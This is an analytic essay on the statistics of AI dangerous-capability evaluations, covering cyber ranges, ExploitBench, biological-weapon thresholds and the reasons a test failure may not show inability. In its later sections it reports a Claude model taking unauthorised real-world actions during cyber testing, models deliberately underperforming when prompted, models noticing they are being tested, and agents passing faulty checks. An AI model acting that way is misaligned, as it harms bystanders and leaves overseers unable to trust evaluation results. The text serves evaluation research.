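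### Zero Energy

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range, which simulates the IT network of an invented company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI had planted a weak route in its earlier ranges for models to find. Zero Energy has no planted route and has stronger security controls, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 1, 2026). AISI scores each run as solved or not solved.

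AISI tested three OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards switched off. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded on all 12 runs. The previous model, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded on all 11 runs it completed, and an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped a twelfth early. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every run.

For a perfect score, the zero-success formula applies with successes and failures swapped, so the 95% lower bound on the success rate is 0.05^(1/n). This bound is 78% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 76% for GPT-6 Astra. Counting the interrupted run as a failure would lower GPT-6 Astra's bound to 66%, but there is little reason to do so because the fault was unrelated to the model.

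The upper bound on Sol's success rate depends on the number of runs, which the introduction to AISI's announcement doesn't give. If AISI ran Sol 12 times, like the other two, Sol could still have a 22% chance of solving this network on each run. With five runs, the bound would be 45%. Even 22% isn't reassuring, because an attacker with ten attempts would then have a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports AISI's caveat that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens (the units of text a model processes) or different prompting. The failures therefore support a claim only about Sol on this network under these conditions.

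All these bounds apply to further runs on Zero Energy. If AISI had drawn Zero Energy at random from a population of similar networks, the results would also give bounds for that population. A model that could solve only 5% of the population would have a 5% chance of being tested on a network it could solve. GPT-6.2 Astra's perfect score would therefore give a lower bound of 5% on the share of these networks it can solve, and Sol's failures would give an upper bound of 95% on Sol's share. More runs on Zero Energy wouldn't change either bound, because they would still test only one network.

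Most readers will rightly conclude more than that, because they know something about how difficult the network is. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that AISI built the network with the security firm SpecterOps and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. A model that reliably breaks into a well-secured network can probably break into many worse ones. Sol's failure on this hard network is only weak evidence that it would fail on easier ones.

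It is less clear how Zero Energy compares with a real company's network. It had automated security controls but no security team watching and responding, so the results don't show whether a model could avoid detection. It was also smaller than most corporate networks and had no cloud systems or real users, so an attacker had fewer ways in but also less to navigate.

A mistake in the set-up also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended. They had no login credentials, but they were effectively in the position of an attacker who already has a foothold. The 12 successes therefore don't show that GPT-6.2 Astra can get into such a network from outside. Sol's failures are slightly more informative because Sol failed even with the extra access. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

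Cost helps explain why evaluators rerun one range instead of building several. Constantin puts GPT-6.2 Astra's median solve at 15.4 hours and $168, so a dozen runs cost about $2,000, much less than the five months of expert work it takes to build a range. But evaluators would learn far more from a second range than from another dozen runs.

AISI describes the results as "a floor, not a ceiling", which is the right way to interpret a success. An earlier negative finding about one of the same models needs more careful interpretation. The company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra in September, and its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the capabilities it observed did not extend to successful attacks on fully hardened targets. "Fully hardened" may be a stricter standard than Zero Energy meets, so both results can be correct. Irregular limited its claim to what it had observed, and the broader claim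 that GPT-6 Astra can't attack hardened networks would have been contradicted in December.

### The Last Ones and its forty failures

AISI's earlier range, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a small, weakly defended company. It has about 20 machines on four subnetworks, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The attack takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full control of the network. *Completing* the range means finishing all 32, but AISI also reports the average number of steps a model finishes. A model that gets stuck at one step may never try the rest, so the steps aren't 32 separate tasks. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) therefore treats the range as a single task with nine milestones.

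The run counts in AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, show how long a record of failure had built up. Six other models had made 40 runs between them with the full budget of 100 million tokens, and none had completed the range. Claude Mythos Preview then completed it in three of its ten runs. The table gives two-sided 95% Clopper–Pearson intervals for the chance of completing this range in one run. The results for May come from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

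| Model | Runs | Completed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Codex, GPT-5.3-Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 each | 0 | 0% to 52% each |
| GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 each | 0 | 0% to 31% each |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April) | 10 | 3 | 7% to 65% |
| GPT-5.5 (May) | 10 | 3 | 7% to 65% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version (May) | 10 | 6 | 26% to 88% |

Pooling the 40 failures gives a one-sided bound of 7.2% on the success rate. A model with a 7.2% success rate would complete three or more runs in ten only about 3% of the time, so the pooled figure would have been a poor forecast for Mythos Preview. The calculation was correct, but it applied to the average of six existing models, and no number of runs with those models could bound the success rate of the next one.

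The zeros were also weaker evidence about the six models than they seemed. If Opus 4.6 and the April version of Mythos Preview were equally likely to complete the range, all three successes in their 20 combined runs would still come from the same model about 21% of the time. Opus 4.6 might have completed the range occasionally if AISI had run it more often. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and Opus 4.6 averaged 16, which supports the view that Mythos Preview was better, but Opus 4.6 was still getting about halfway.

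Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, so its ten failures were the state of the art for about two months. Results on a second range, Cooling Tower, changed even faster. Cooling Tower simulates an attack on industrial control systems, and Mythos Preview did not complete it in April. In early May, Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* still reported that no model had. AISI's May update then recorded three completions in ten runs by a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, meaning a later saved version of the same model. A claim that a model lacks a capability can therefore become outdated while the model's name stays the same.

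AISI had worded the April result carefully enough that this did not contradict it. It wrote that failing Cooling Tower did not necessarily show that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems, because the model had got stuck in the ordinary IT sections and had barely attempted the industrial ones. AISI likewise inferred from The Last Ones that Mythos Preview could attack "small, weakly defended" company systems once it had access, and left open whether it could attack well-defended ones.

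AISI's harder range, Zero Energy, did not last long either. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that it had expected the range to hold for much longer. This pattern is common. *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Stanford's AI Index as describing evaluations meant to be hard for years as saturated within months. If a decision concerns a model that will stay in use for a year, a result showing no dangerous capability needs an expiry date as well as an uncertainty interval.

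### The Kimi K3 assessment

In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. CAISI (2026) published the preliminary results on July 23, and Moonshot planned to release the weights by July 27. Nobody can withdraw weights once they are published, so a claim that the model lacked dangerous capabilities would have mattered a great deal at that point.

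The main test was ExploitBench, a set of 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model has to turn each vulnerability into a working exploit, and it earns credit for the milestones it reaches. The highest milestone is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. Kimi K3 reached it on none of the 41, while the most capable models reached it on an average of 20.

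Zero successes in 41 tasks gives a 95% upper bound of 7.0% on the chance of reaching the top milestone. The comparison with other models provides the positive control that Kaur recommends, which makes the result much more informative than the bound alone. A model that succeeded on half the tasks would have less than one chance in a billion of failing 41 in a row, so Kimi K3, as tested, was clearly not as good as the leading models. The result doesn't rule out a success rate of one in 15, which might be enough for an attacker with a list of vulnerabilities to try.

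The bound also assumes that the 41 tasks are independent, although they all concern one piece of software. That is reasonable for a claim about V8, but a claim about software in general would need a higher bound. Qiu measured a correlation of 0.04 between tasks from the same code repository. Even that low correlation would reduce the 41 tasks to the equivalent of about 16 independent ones and raise the bound to roughly 17%. A higher correlation would raise it much further.

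Later results on the same benchmark show that a score can drop sharply on new tasks. In September, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench. A perfect score on 41 independent tasks has a lower bound of 93%. But the same model scored 39.0% on a version rebuilt from vulnerabilities of the previous three months, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, which takes the figure from OpenAI. The interval from 93% to 100% allowed for luck in drawing tasks from the old population, and the new tasks evidently came from a different one. Here the old tasks were easier, so the first score overstated how well the model would do on the new ones. If the tasks that matter were instead easier than the ones in the test, a claim that a model lacks a capability would be unreliable.

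CAISI's charts include 95% confidence intervals for the ExploitBench scores and for an overall measure of cyber capability. CAISI calculates the overall measure with a method inspired by item response theory, on a scale where 400 points (2.3 points on the Rasch scale used earlier) mean a tenfold change in the odds of solving a task. Kimi K3's interval is wider than those of the other models because its estimate comes from ExploitBench alone. CAISI says the way it had to host the model limited the choice of tests. The wider interval appropriately reflects the smaller number of tasks, but an interval from one benchmark can't show whether a model is unusually strong at some other kind of attack.

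The wording of CAISI's conclusions roughly matches the strength of the evidence. CAISI wrote that Kimi K3 performed "significantly below" the leading models, but only "above" GLM-5.2, an earlier open-weight model that scored 24% on ExploitBench to Kimi K3's 32%. On the top milestone, it wrote that Kimi K3 had failed to develop such exploits, without claiming that the model lacked the ability. This is the most modest of the four readings of "the model cannot do it".

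Kimi K3 also attempted The Last Ones ten times and completed it once, while the strongest models completed it six and seven times in ten. The 95% interval for Kimi K3's success rate runs from 0.3% to 45%. The gap between one and six completions is not quite significant at the 5% level, because two equally good models would split seven successes at least that unevenly about 6% of the time. The difference is clearer in the average step counts, which were 17 for Kimi K3 and 28.5 for the strongest models.

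Because of that single completion, CAISI could conclude that Kimi K3 can autonomously attack small, weakly defended company systems when directed to do so and given network access. If Kimi K3's true success rate is 10%, it had a 35% chance of failing all ten runs and finishing with no completions, like Opus 4.6. The two models' results were otherwise very similar. Kimi K3's other nine runs averaged about 15 steps, slightly fewer than the average for Opus 4.6's ten runs. A reader who looked only at completions would see a difference between the models that may come from one lucky run.

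### "Cannot rule out" and "falls short"

Developers publish their conclusions in *system cards*, reports that describe a model's tests and risks. They usually compare the model with a capability threshold defined in words. As OpenAI described its highest cyber threshold, Critical, in August 2026, a model meets it if it can, without human help, produce working exploits for previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems. A model also meets it if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack from start to finish against hardened targets, given only a general goal.

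One simulated network can provide some evidence on the second criterion. GPT-6.2 Astra was given a general goal, found a route that nobody had planted and completed the attack 12 times. AISI considers this support for OpenAI's Critical rating of the model. The first criterion concerns *many* systems, so results from a single network could never establish it, and neither criterion specifies a success rate. To show that a model is not Critical, an evaluator would need evidence against both criteria across a range of targets.

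In August, before GPT-6 Astra's release, OpenAI announced that the model's preliminary results were strong enough that "we cannot rule out Critical capability level at this time". In the language of hypothesis tests, the evaluator has failed to reject the hypothesis that the capability is present. This can happen because the model did well, as OpenAI reported here, or because the test was too small to rule out much, as with the ten hard tasks of the running example. A report that says a capability can't be ruled out should therefore include the results behind that statement, so that readers can tell which explanation applies.

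"Cannot rule out" is still a sensible standard for deciding whether to act, because it puts the burden of proof on anyone claiming that a model lacks a dangerous capability. The uncertainty from a small test then leads to more safeguards rather than fewer.

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model with CB-1 capabilities could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon. A CB-2 model could in practice replace the rare expert talent that limits the development of new ones. In three system cards during 2026, Anthropic placed its models between the two, with differing degrees of confidence:

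- In June, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 did not cross the CB-2 threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced groups.
- In July, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as below CB-2 as well, having assessed that its risk in this area did not exceed that of Mythos 5.
- In September, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 fell short of CB-2 and held that judgment "with some uncertainty".

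The June and July conclusions are the same, but the July one relies partly on the June one. If Mythos 5 was a close call, being no riskier than Mythos 5 shows that a model is below the threshold only if that call was right. Showing that one model is no more capable than another can also take hundreds of tasks that both models attempt, as in the earlier comparison.

Biology test sets are much smaller than that. ABC-Bench has three tasks, so a model that failed all of them could still succeed on up to 63% of similar tasks. The *Beam Model Technical Report* used two of the three, which would raise that bound to 78%. OpenAI's Bio-Probe has 21 items. If each is scored as right or wrong, a model that gets 10 right has a 95% interval from 26% to 70%, and the interval should be wider because the items come from only seven academics. None of these sets is large enough by itself to support a claim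 that a model lacks a capability.

The contents page of Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview lists work by expert red teams, two trials that measure how much a model helps people (where the sample size is the number of participants, not tasks), several automated evaluations for CB-1 and just one for CB-2. In its outside review of the Mythos 5.1 decision, MCNAIR points out this dependence on evaluations that need a lot of human labour. The newest automated CB-2 evaluation that MCNAIR knew of came from the Claude Opus 4.8 card, published on May 28. Experts can judge things that a scoring program can't, such as whether a plan would save a specialist any time. But they can examine only a few cases, and another group might reach a different verdict.

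Other people also tend to drop the hedges when they summarise these judgments. The September conclusion was expressed with some doubt, but MCNAIR's own review paraphrases it as a finding that the model was unable to replace the necessary expertise. A news summary, *Behold Mythos!*, reports that Anthropic believes Mythos 5 "cannot substitute for human expertise" in developing such weapons, although Anthropic had described that judgment as much less clear than before.

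### Why developers combine several kinds of evidence

Anthropic no longer relies on a single test to decide whether a model has a dangerous capability. Under the version of its safety policy adopted in February 2026, it puts less emphasis on ruling capabilities in or out and more on an overall assessment of risk, according to *Section 2*, a summary of the Mythos Preview card. Evaluators usually avoid relying on one test because, as AISI says, no single benchmark measures capability precisely. AISI has many short cyber tasks, but they test skills in isolation. It tests whole attacks on cyber ranges, and it has very few of these.

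The argument has some statistical merit. If three findings each halve the odds that a model is dangerous, together they reduce the odds to an eighth, even if none is convincing alone. But this only works if the findings' errors are independent. An automated test and a red team that use the same weak prompts may miss the same ability, and a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test could distort all the evidence.

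An overall assessment also gives the developer more freedom. An outsider can calculate how often a dangerous model would pass a test with a fixed threshold and a fixed number of trials, but not if the developer decides after seeing the results how much each piece of evidence counts. Developers could keep most of the benefit of an overall assessment by writing down in advance which results would change their minds. MCNAIR could then have checked Anthropic's September judgment against a plan instead of reconstructing the reasoning from public documents.

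### What the reports disclose

The government institutes are fairly open about sample sizes. The next table compares four of their reports, including AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026).

| Report | Tasks and attempts | Uncertainty shown |
|---|---|---|
| AISI on Mythos Preview (April) | Runs on The Last Ones for every model, 5 or 10 at full budget | Lowest and highest run |
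| AISI on the speed of progress (May) | 10 runs on each range; 6 short-suite tasks of eight hours or more | 95% bootstrap intervals for time horizons; lowest and highest run on The Last Ones |
| AISI on open-weight models (July) | 70 short tasks with 5 attempts each; 10 runs on The Last Ones | Lowest and highest run on The Last Ones |
| CAISI on Kimi K3 (July) | 41 ExploitBench tasks; 10 runs on The Last Ones | 95% confidence intervals, except on The Last Ones |

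The band from the lowest to the highest run shows how much the runs differed. It is easy to mistake for a confidence interval, but adding runs can only widen the band, whereas it normally narrows a confidence interval. Readers have to calculate the confidence interval for completions of the cyber range themselves, using the counts the institutes publish.

AISI's July report also divides the 70 tasks by difficulty, into 18 for technical non-experts, 25 for apprentices, 19 for practitioners and 8 for experts. This breakdown helps in judging a negative result, because a model that failed all eight expert tasks on all five attempts could still be able to solve up to 31% of such tasks at least once in five attempts. AISI treats comparisons on its ranges as weaker evidence than comparisons on the short tasks because it has so few ranges. It also says it can't tell from a stalled run whether the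 model lacked a hacking skill or couldn't sustain a long plan.

Percentages without counts are harder to use. Digital Watch lists expert-level success rates from AISI's tests of 71.4% for GPT-5.5, 68.6% for Mythos Preview, 52.4% for GPT-5.4 and 48.6% for Claude Opus 4.7. All four figures are consistent with 105 attempts per model, for instance five attempts at each of 21 tasks. If each model did make 105 attempts, GPT-5.5 succeeded on only three more than Mythos Preview, which is too small a difference to support any conclusion about which model is more capable.

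Small samples also limit what the institutes can conclude from success. In AISI's May report, Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest short-suite tasks on every attempt, but the 95% lower bound on the share of such tasks it can solve is only 61%. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six every time within a limit of 2.5 million tokens. It solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the limit, so its earlier shortfall reflected the limit more than the model's ability. AISI keeps the limit to compare models over time, and warns that results under it understate what models can do.

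None of the four reports gives a success rate below which a capability would count as absent. The institutes mostly compare models with one another, so they have less need for one. OpenAI and Anthropic do set thresholds in advance, but in words such as "many" and "meaningfully help". Anyone checking whether a test was large enough must first translate these words into a rate, as Bukkapatnam and Karuturi did in their audit of negative findings. To set a rate for CB-2 before testing, Anthropic would have to state how often, and on what sample of problems, a model must match a rare expert for that expert to count as replaceable. Testing against a threshold of 10%, for example, would require at least 29 independent and representative problems.

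## When failing a task does not show inability

A model can have an ability and still fail every task that tests it. The run may stop too early, the task may be impossible, or the grader may reject a correct solution. The model may also lack a tool it needs, refuse to take part, or hold back on purpose. Adding more tasks of the same kind does not fix these problems. In *Connecting Capability Evals to Danger Thresholds*, a talk about tests developed at Anthropic, Duvenaud (2024) points out that a narrow task can be trivial or impossible depending on its set-up. For example, misleading a novice may be easy, while misleading an expert is very hard.

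### Correcting the upper bound

Suppose a model could succeed at a share p of tasks, but the evaluation shows this in only a fraction s of those cases. The evaluator then sees a success rate of s × p. In the running example, the model fails all 40 tasks on one attempt each, which gives an upper bound of 7.2% on s × p, and so a bound of 7.2% divided by s on p. If s is 0.5, the bound on p is 14.4%. For the ten hard tasks alone, the same s raises the bound from 25.9% to 51.8%. If s is below about 0.26, those ten failures set no limit on p.

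Repeating attempts helps only with some causes of failure. If an unreliable server ruins half of all attempts at random, a model that can always solve a task will fail ten attempts in a row only 0.1% of the time. But if half the tasks are impossible, s remains 0.5 however often the evaluator repeats them.

The correction also assumes that misses on different tasks are independent, which is wrong if one cause affects every task at once. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the model lacks a tool it needs for all 40 tasks. The chance of 40 failures is then

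(1 − s) + s × (1 − p)⁴⁰

With s at 0.5, the chance of failing every task is at least 50%, even for a model that would solve them all with the right tool. The upper bound is therefore 100%, not 14.4%. The bound falls below 100% only if the evaluator is more than 95% sure that no single cause would make every task fail. At 97% confidence, the bound is 9.2%.

### Token and time limits

Evaluators usually stop a run after a set number of tokens, turns or hours. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a March 2026 study by AISI with Irregular, found that recent models could make use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. AISI warns that a model with 5% success at 2 million tokens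 might reach 30% at 50 million. In that case, s would be one-sixth at the smaller budget, and the 7.2% bound would rise to 43%.

Token limits affect the longest tasks most. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that the fewest tokens any agent needed for a task rose roughly in line with the time a skilled person takes. An hour-long task takes millions of tokens, and a week-long one takes billions. A hard task in the running example takes a skilled person 7.4 hours, so by AISI's fitted relationship it needs four to seven times as many tokens as a one-hour task. A limit of 2.5 million tokens would probably cut off most attempts at it, whatever the model's ability. No model that AISI tested completed The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens.

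The next table shows how much results changed with larger budgets. The first two rows come from AISI. The other rows come from *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* and average over six models. In those rows, the lower budget is a typical published budget, or the top of the range where published budgets vary.

| Tasks | Lower budget (tokens) | Higher budget (tokens) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
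| Cyber tasks, best models | 2.5 million | 50 million | 80% time horizon from about 2 to 14 hours |
| Cyber tasks, one recent model | 2.5 million | 50 million | 80% time horizon from about 40 minutes to 4 hours |
| FrontierMath (12 advanced mathematics problems) | 1 million | 10 million | +11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | +11.9 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | +1.3 points |
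| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | +0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | +0.3 points |

A larger budget doesn't always help. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), one model regularly ran out of tokens on Cybench, but a much larger budget would have improved its success rate only negligibly. The model seems to have used its tokens unproductively, so hitting the limit does not prove that the limit caused the failure. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) recalculated how completed runs would have scored with less money. Success on Cybench rose with spending, but on a test of defensive security work the most expensive runs did not necessarily score best.

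Evaluators can check whether the score is still rising when the budget runs out. On a set of 71 cyber tasks, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* found that all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens, so even those scores are lower bounds. On The Last Ones, the oldest model tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5, levelled off at a low score within the 100-million-token budget. This plateau is better evidence of a real limit, although other tools might still have raised the score.

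### Tools, feedback and refusals

Changing the rules of a test can affect scores as much as changing the budget. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* also let models submit new answers after their first one, which raised scores by 6 points (FrontierMath) to 17 points (Humanity's Last Exam). On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 25 points if the model learned whether each answer was right and 9 points if it did not. The relevant figure depends on whether the attacker can tell when an attempt has worked.

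Better tools can have an even larger effect. In Barnett and Thiergart's GPT-4 Turbo example, the success rate was 5% with weaker software and 71% with better software. If the software in the running example missed the same share of successes as that weaker software, s would be 0.07 and the 40 failures would set no limit on the model's success rate.

Internet access can affect every task at once. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute gave agents internet access in cyber tests because attackers would have it. In 9 of 43 runs, Claude Mythos 5 then took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI has since tightened its controls and no longer provides internet access as standard in its cyber tests.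 This is sensible, but a model that fails without the internet might succeed for an attacker who has it, and adding more offline tasks can't show whether it would. Errors in the set-up can also help a model, as the extra access in Zero Energy did.

Refusals are easier to deal with because an evaluator can usually see them in the record of a run. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes it as standard to run cyber evaluations without the cyber safeguards that protect released models. The model itself may still refuse some tasks. If it refuses 10 of the 40 tasks in the running example and fails the rest, the evaluator should calculate the bound from the other 30, which gives 9.5%. This leaves no evidence about the 10 refused tasks, which may be the most dangerous ones, since developers train models to refuse dangerous requests.

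### Broken tasks and graders that miss correct solutions

*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) sorts task faults into three groups: unclear or incomplete instructions, tests that check the wrong thing, and files or software that prevent a solution. Any of these faults can make a capable model fail.

Faulty tasks tend to collect among those that no model solves. Lue Chee Lip, Moraski and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?*, examined 639 command-line tasks, including 125 that no agent had legitimately solved. They found evidence that 78 of the 125 were sound:

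| Finding | Tasks |
|---|---|
| The task's own reference solution worked, and the audit found no disqualifying fault | 78 |
| The reference solution failed | 14 |
| Technical faults caused at least half the failures | 8 |
| There was evidence that agents could pass only by exploiting a faulty check | 4 |
| There was too little evidence that the task was solvable | 21 |

On one of the tasks with technical faults, all 18 attempts broke down before the agent had done any substantial work. Its score was 0%, the same as that of a task without faults that agents had failed 33 times.

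If the 40 tasks in the running example had the same mix, only about 25 would be known to be sound, and the bound would rise from 7.2% to 11.3%. The real mix might well be better, because every agent had failed the 125 tasks. Broken tasks make up a larger share of those than of the tasks a single weak model fails, since a weak model also fails many sound tasks.

Tasks can still be faulty after people have reviewed them. OpenAI wanted to use SWE-bench, a set of software repair tasks, in its assessments of dangerous capabilities, but it found overly specific tests and unclear instructions, so it created a checked version (*Introducing SWE-bench Verified*). *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports a later OpenAI audit of frequently failed tasks, which covered 27.6% of the checked set and found serious faults in 59% of the tasks it examined. Tasks whose tests reject correct solutions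 therefore made up about 16% of the checked set. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so faulty tests could account for most of the remaining failures.

*Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) concludes that reviewing a benchmark once is not enough over its lifetime. Tasks can also break after a review. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) found that website changes had broken 13 of 46 browser tasks in a computer-use benchmark.

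Some audits count faults that make tasks too easy as well as faults that make them too hard, so their totals overstate the number of false failures. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) repaired or removed 480 of 731 software tasks, some because the instructions gave away part of the solution. *Veritas* (2026) found that the graders for 27 of 82 tasks in one agent benchmark accepted a wrong answer or rejected a correct one. In another benchmark, the AI judge rejected a correct but differently worded answer on 47 of 500 tasks.

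In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) reviewed 150 recorded failures from five benchmarks and judged that 15.3% were wrongly scored as failures (95% interval 10.4% to 22.0%). In 10.7% of the 150, the agent had succeeded but the grader missed it, and in 4.7% the task was broken. One broken task asked about the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery data.

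An evaluator can't use the 10.7% as 1 − s, because it is a share of recorded failures, while s is a share of real successes. If a benchmark records 50% success and 10.7% of the failures are really successes, its grader catches 90% of real successes. If the benchmark records 10% success and the same share of failures are really successes, the grader catches 51%. When a model has no recorded successes, the best check is to read the runs. If the 10.7% that Dong and colleagues found also applied to the running example, about 43 of the 400 recorded failures would really be successes.

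### Awareness of being tested

A model might also underperform because it recognises that it is being tested. In December 2025, AISI reported that models could sometimes underperform deliberately when prompted to, but it had no evidence that they did so spontaneously. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

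The 96% can't be converted into a value of s, because a model can recognise a test without doing worse on it, and because alignment evaluations measure how a model behaves rather than what it is able to do. s. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, argues that Anthropic measures how often the model notices a test but offers little or no estimate of how this changes its behaviour. If awareness did lower capability scores, it could do so on every task at once, so dividing the bound by s would not correct for it. For now, anyone who claims that a capability is absent has to state the assumption that the model was trying.

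### A model of missed capabilities

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, show mathematically how insensitive tests bias an estimate of danger. They place all dangerous capabilities on one scale and give the AI system a true level y. The evaluator tests at many levels, and the estimate is the highest level at which a test detects the capability. Tests above y always fail. Below y, the tests have a sensitivity r(u) at each level u, which measures how readily they detect a capability of that level. The chance of detecting nothing above some level x is

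exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from x to y

If the sensitivity is a constant k, this becomes e^(−k(y − x)). When y is well above zero, the estimate is too low by 1/k on average, and by more than 3/k about 5% of the time. The 3 is −ln 0.05 rounded, as in the rule of three.

In a small evaluation, k is roughly the number of tasks per level multiplied by s, so halving s harms the estimate as much as removing half the tasks. With four tasks per level and s at 0.5, k is 2 and the estimate is half a level too low on average. With only one task per level, as might happen at the hardest levels, k is 0.5 and the estimate is two levels too low on average.

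Bova and colleagues illustrate this on a scale from 0 to 10 with a danger threshold at 5. If k is 0.5 throughout, there is an 8% chance that the tests still haven't detected the crossing when the system reaches level 10. If k drops to 0.1 above level 6, because nobody has built tests for greater dangers, the chance rises to 41%. If testing covers only high levels, the estimate stays far too low until the system is already dangerous, so nobody sees the threshold approaching.

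These numbers are illustrative. Bova and colleagues examined published evaluations by METR and Apollo Research, another testing organisation, and concluded that sensitivity is hard to infer from real results. Their formula also treats misses at different levels as independent, so a missing tool would undermine it just as it would the simple correction. The formula is most useful for showing that a test set needs enough sensitive tasks on both sides of the threshold.

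### What the remedies cost

The easiest check is to run a reference solution through each task and its grader. The 28,801 runs in Lue Chee Lip and colleagues' records include 1,605 of these. A successful run shows that one solution works, but not that the grader accepts others, and 53 of the 78 apparently sound tasks had only one. Evaluators should repeat the check whenever they change the test environment. *Permission Denied* (2026) does this under its strictest security settings, because tight restrictions can make a task impossible rather than just harder. AISI's new limits on internet access would also warrant this check.

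Having a person solve each task is better evidence that the instructions are clear, but it takes scarce expert time. A hinted run takes much less of it. The evaluator gives the model the key idea and checks whether it can finish the task with the same tools. Success shows that the tools, instructions and grader work, which a reference script only partly tests. If hinted runs succeed on 36 of the 40 tasks in the running example, the evaluator can set aside the other four and report a bound of 8.0%. But a hinted run may need fewer tokens than an unaided one, so its success doesn't show that the original token budget was large enough.

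To check that the budget is large enough, evaluators have to raise it until the score stops rising. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" on this basis. Its runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. At those prices, the 400 attempts in the running example would cost between $4,000 and $24,000, and probably more than $4,000 because failed runs tend to use up the budget. Reporting how runs ended also helps. *Permission Denied* distinguishes runs that reached at least 95% of the time limit, runs that stopped unusually early, and runs that produced a wrong solution. Wrong solutions with plenty of time left are better evidence of inability than timeouts.

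Partial-progress scoring can reveal an ability before the first complete success. Suppose an attack has eight stages and a model has a 70% chance of passing each one. It would complete the whole attack 6% of the time, so it would have a 55% chance of failing all of its first ten runs. The stage results would show its partial progress. But its average of 2.2 stages passed could also come from a model that nearly always stops at the third stage and never finishes, so evaluators need the results for each stage, not just the average. They also have to define the stages and allow for other routes to the goal. Dong and colleagues point out that if an AI judge awards the partial credit, it needs validating too.

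Any remaining uncertainty calls for a safety margin, meaning that the developer acts before the tests detect the dangerous level. In Bova and colleagues' model, if k is 0.5, a developer who acts when tests detect level 3 has a 63% chance of acting before the system passes level 5. Raising that chance to 95% would take a margin of six levels, which is more than the distance from zero to the threshold. With more sensitive tests, where k is 2, a margin of 1.5 levels is enough.

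A wide safety margin also burdens legitimate users. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company was unsure of its September judgment on CB-2, so it kept its predecessor's biological safeguards on Claude Fable 5.1, the general release of the same model as Mythos 5.1. It also chose a wider safety margin for cyber requests because the model's abilities had grown, and accepted that its filters would continue to block some harmless requests.
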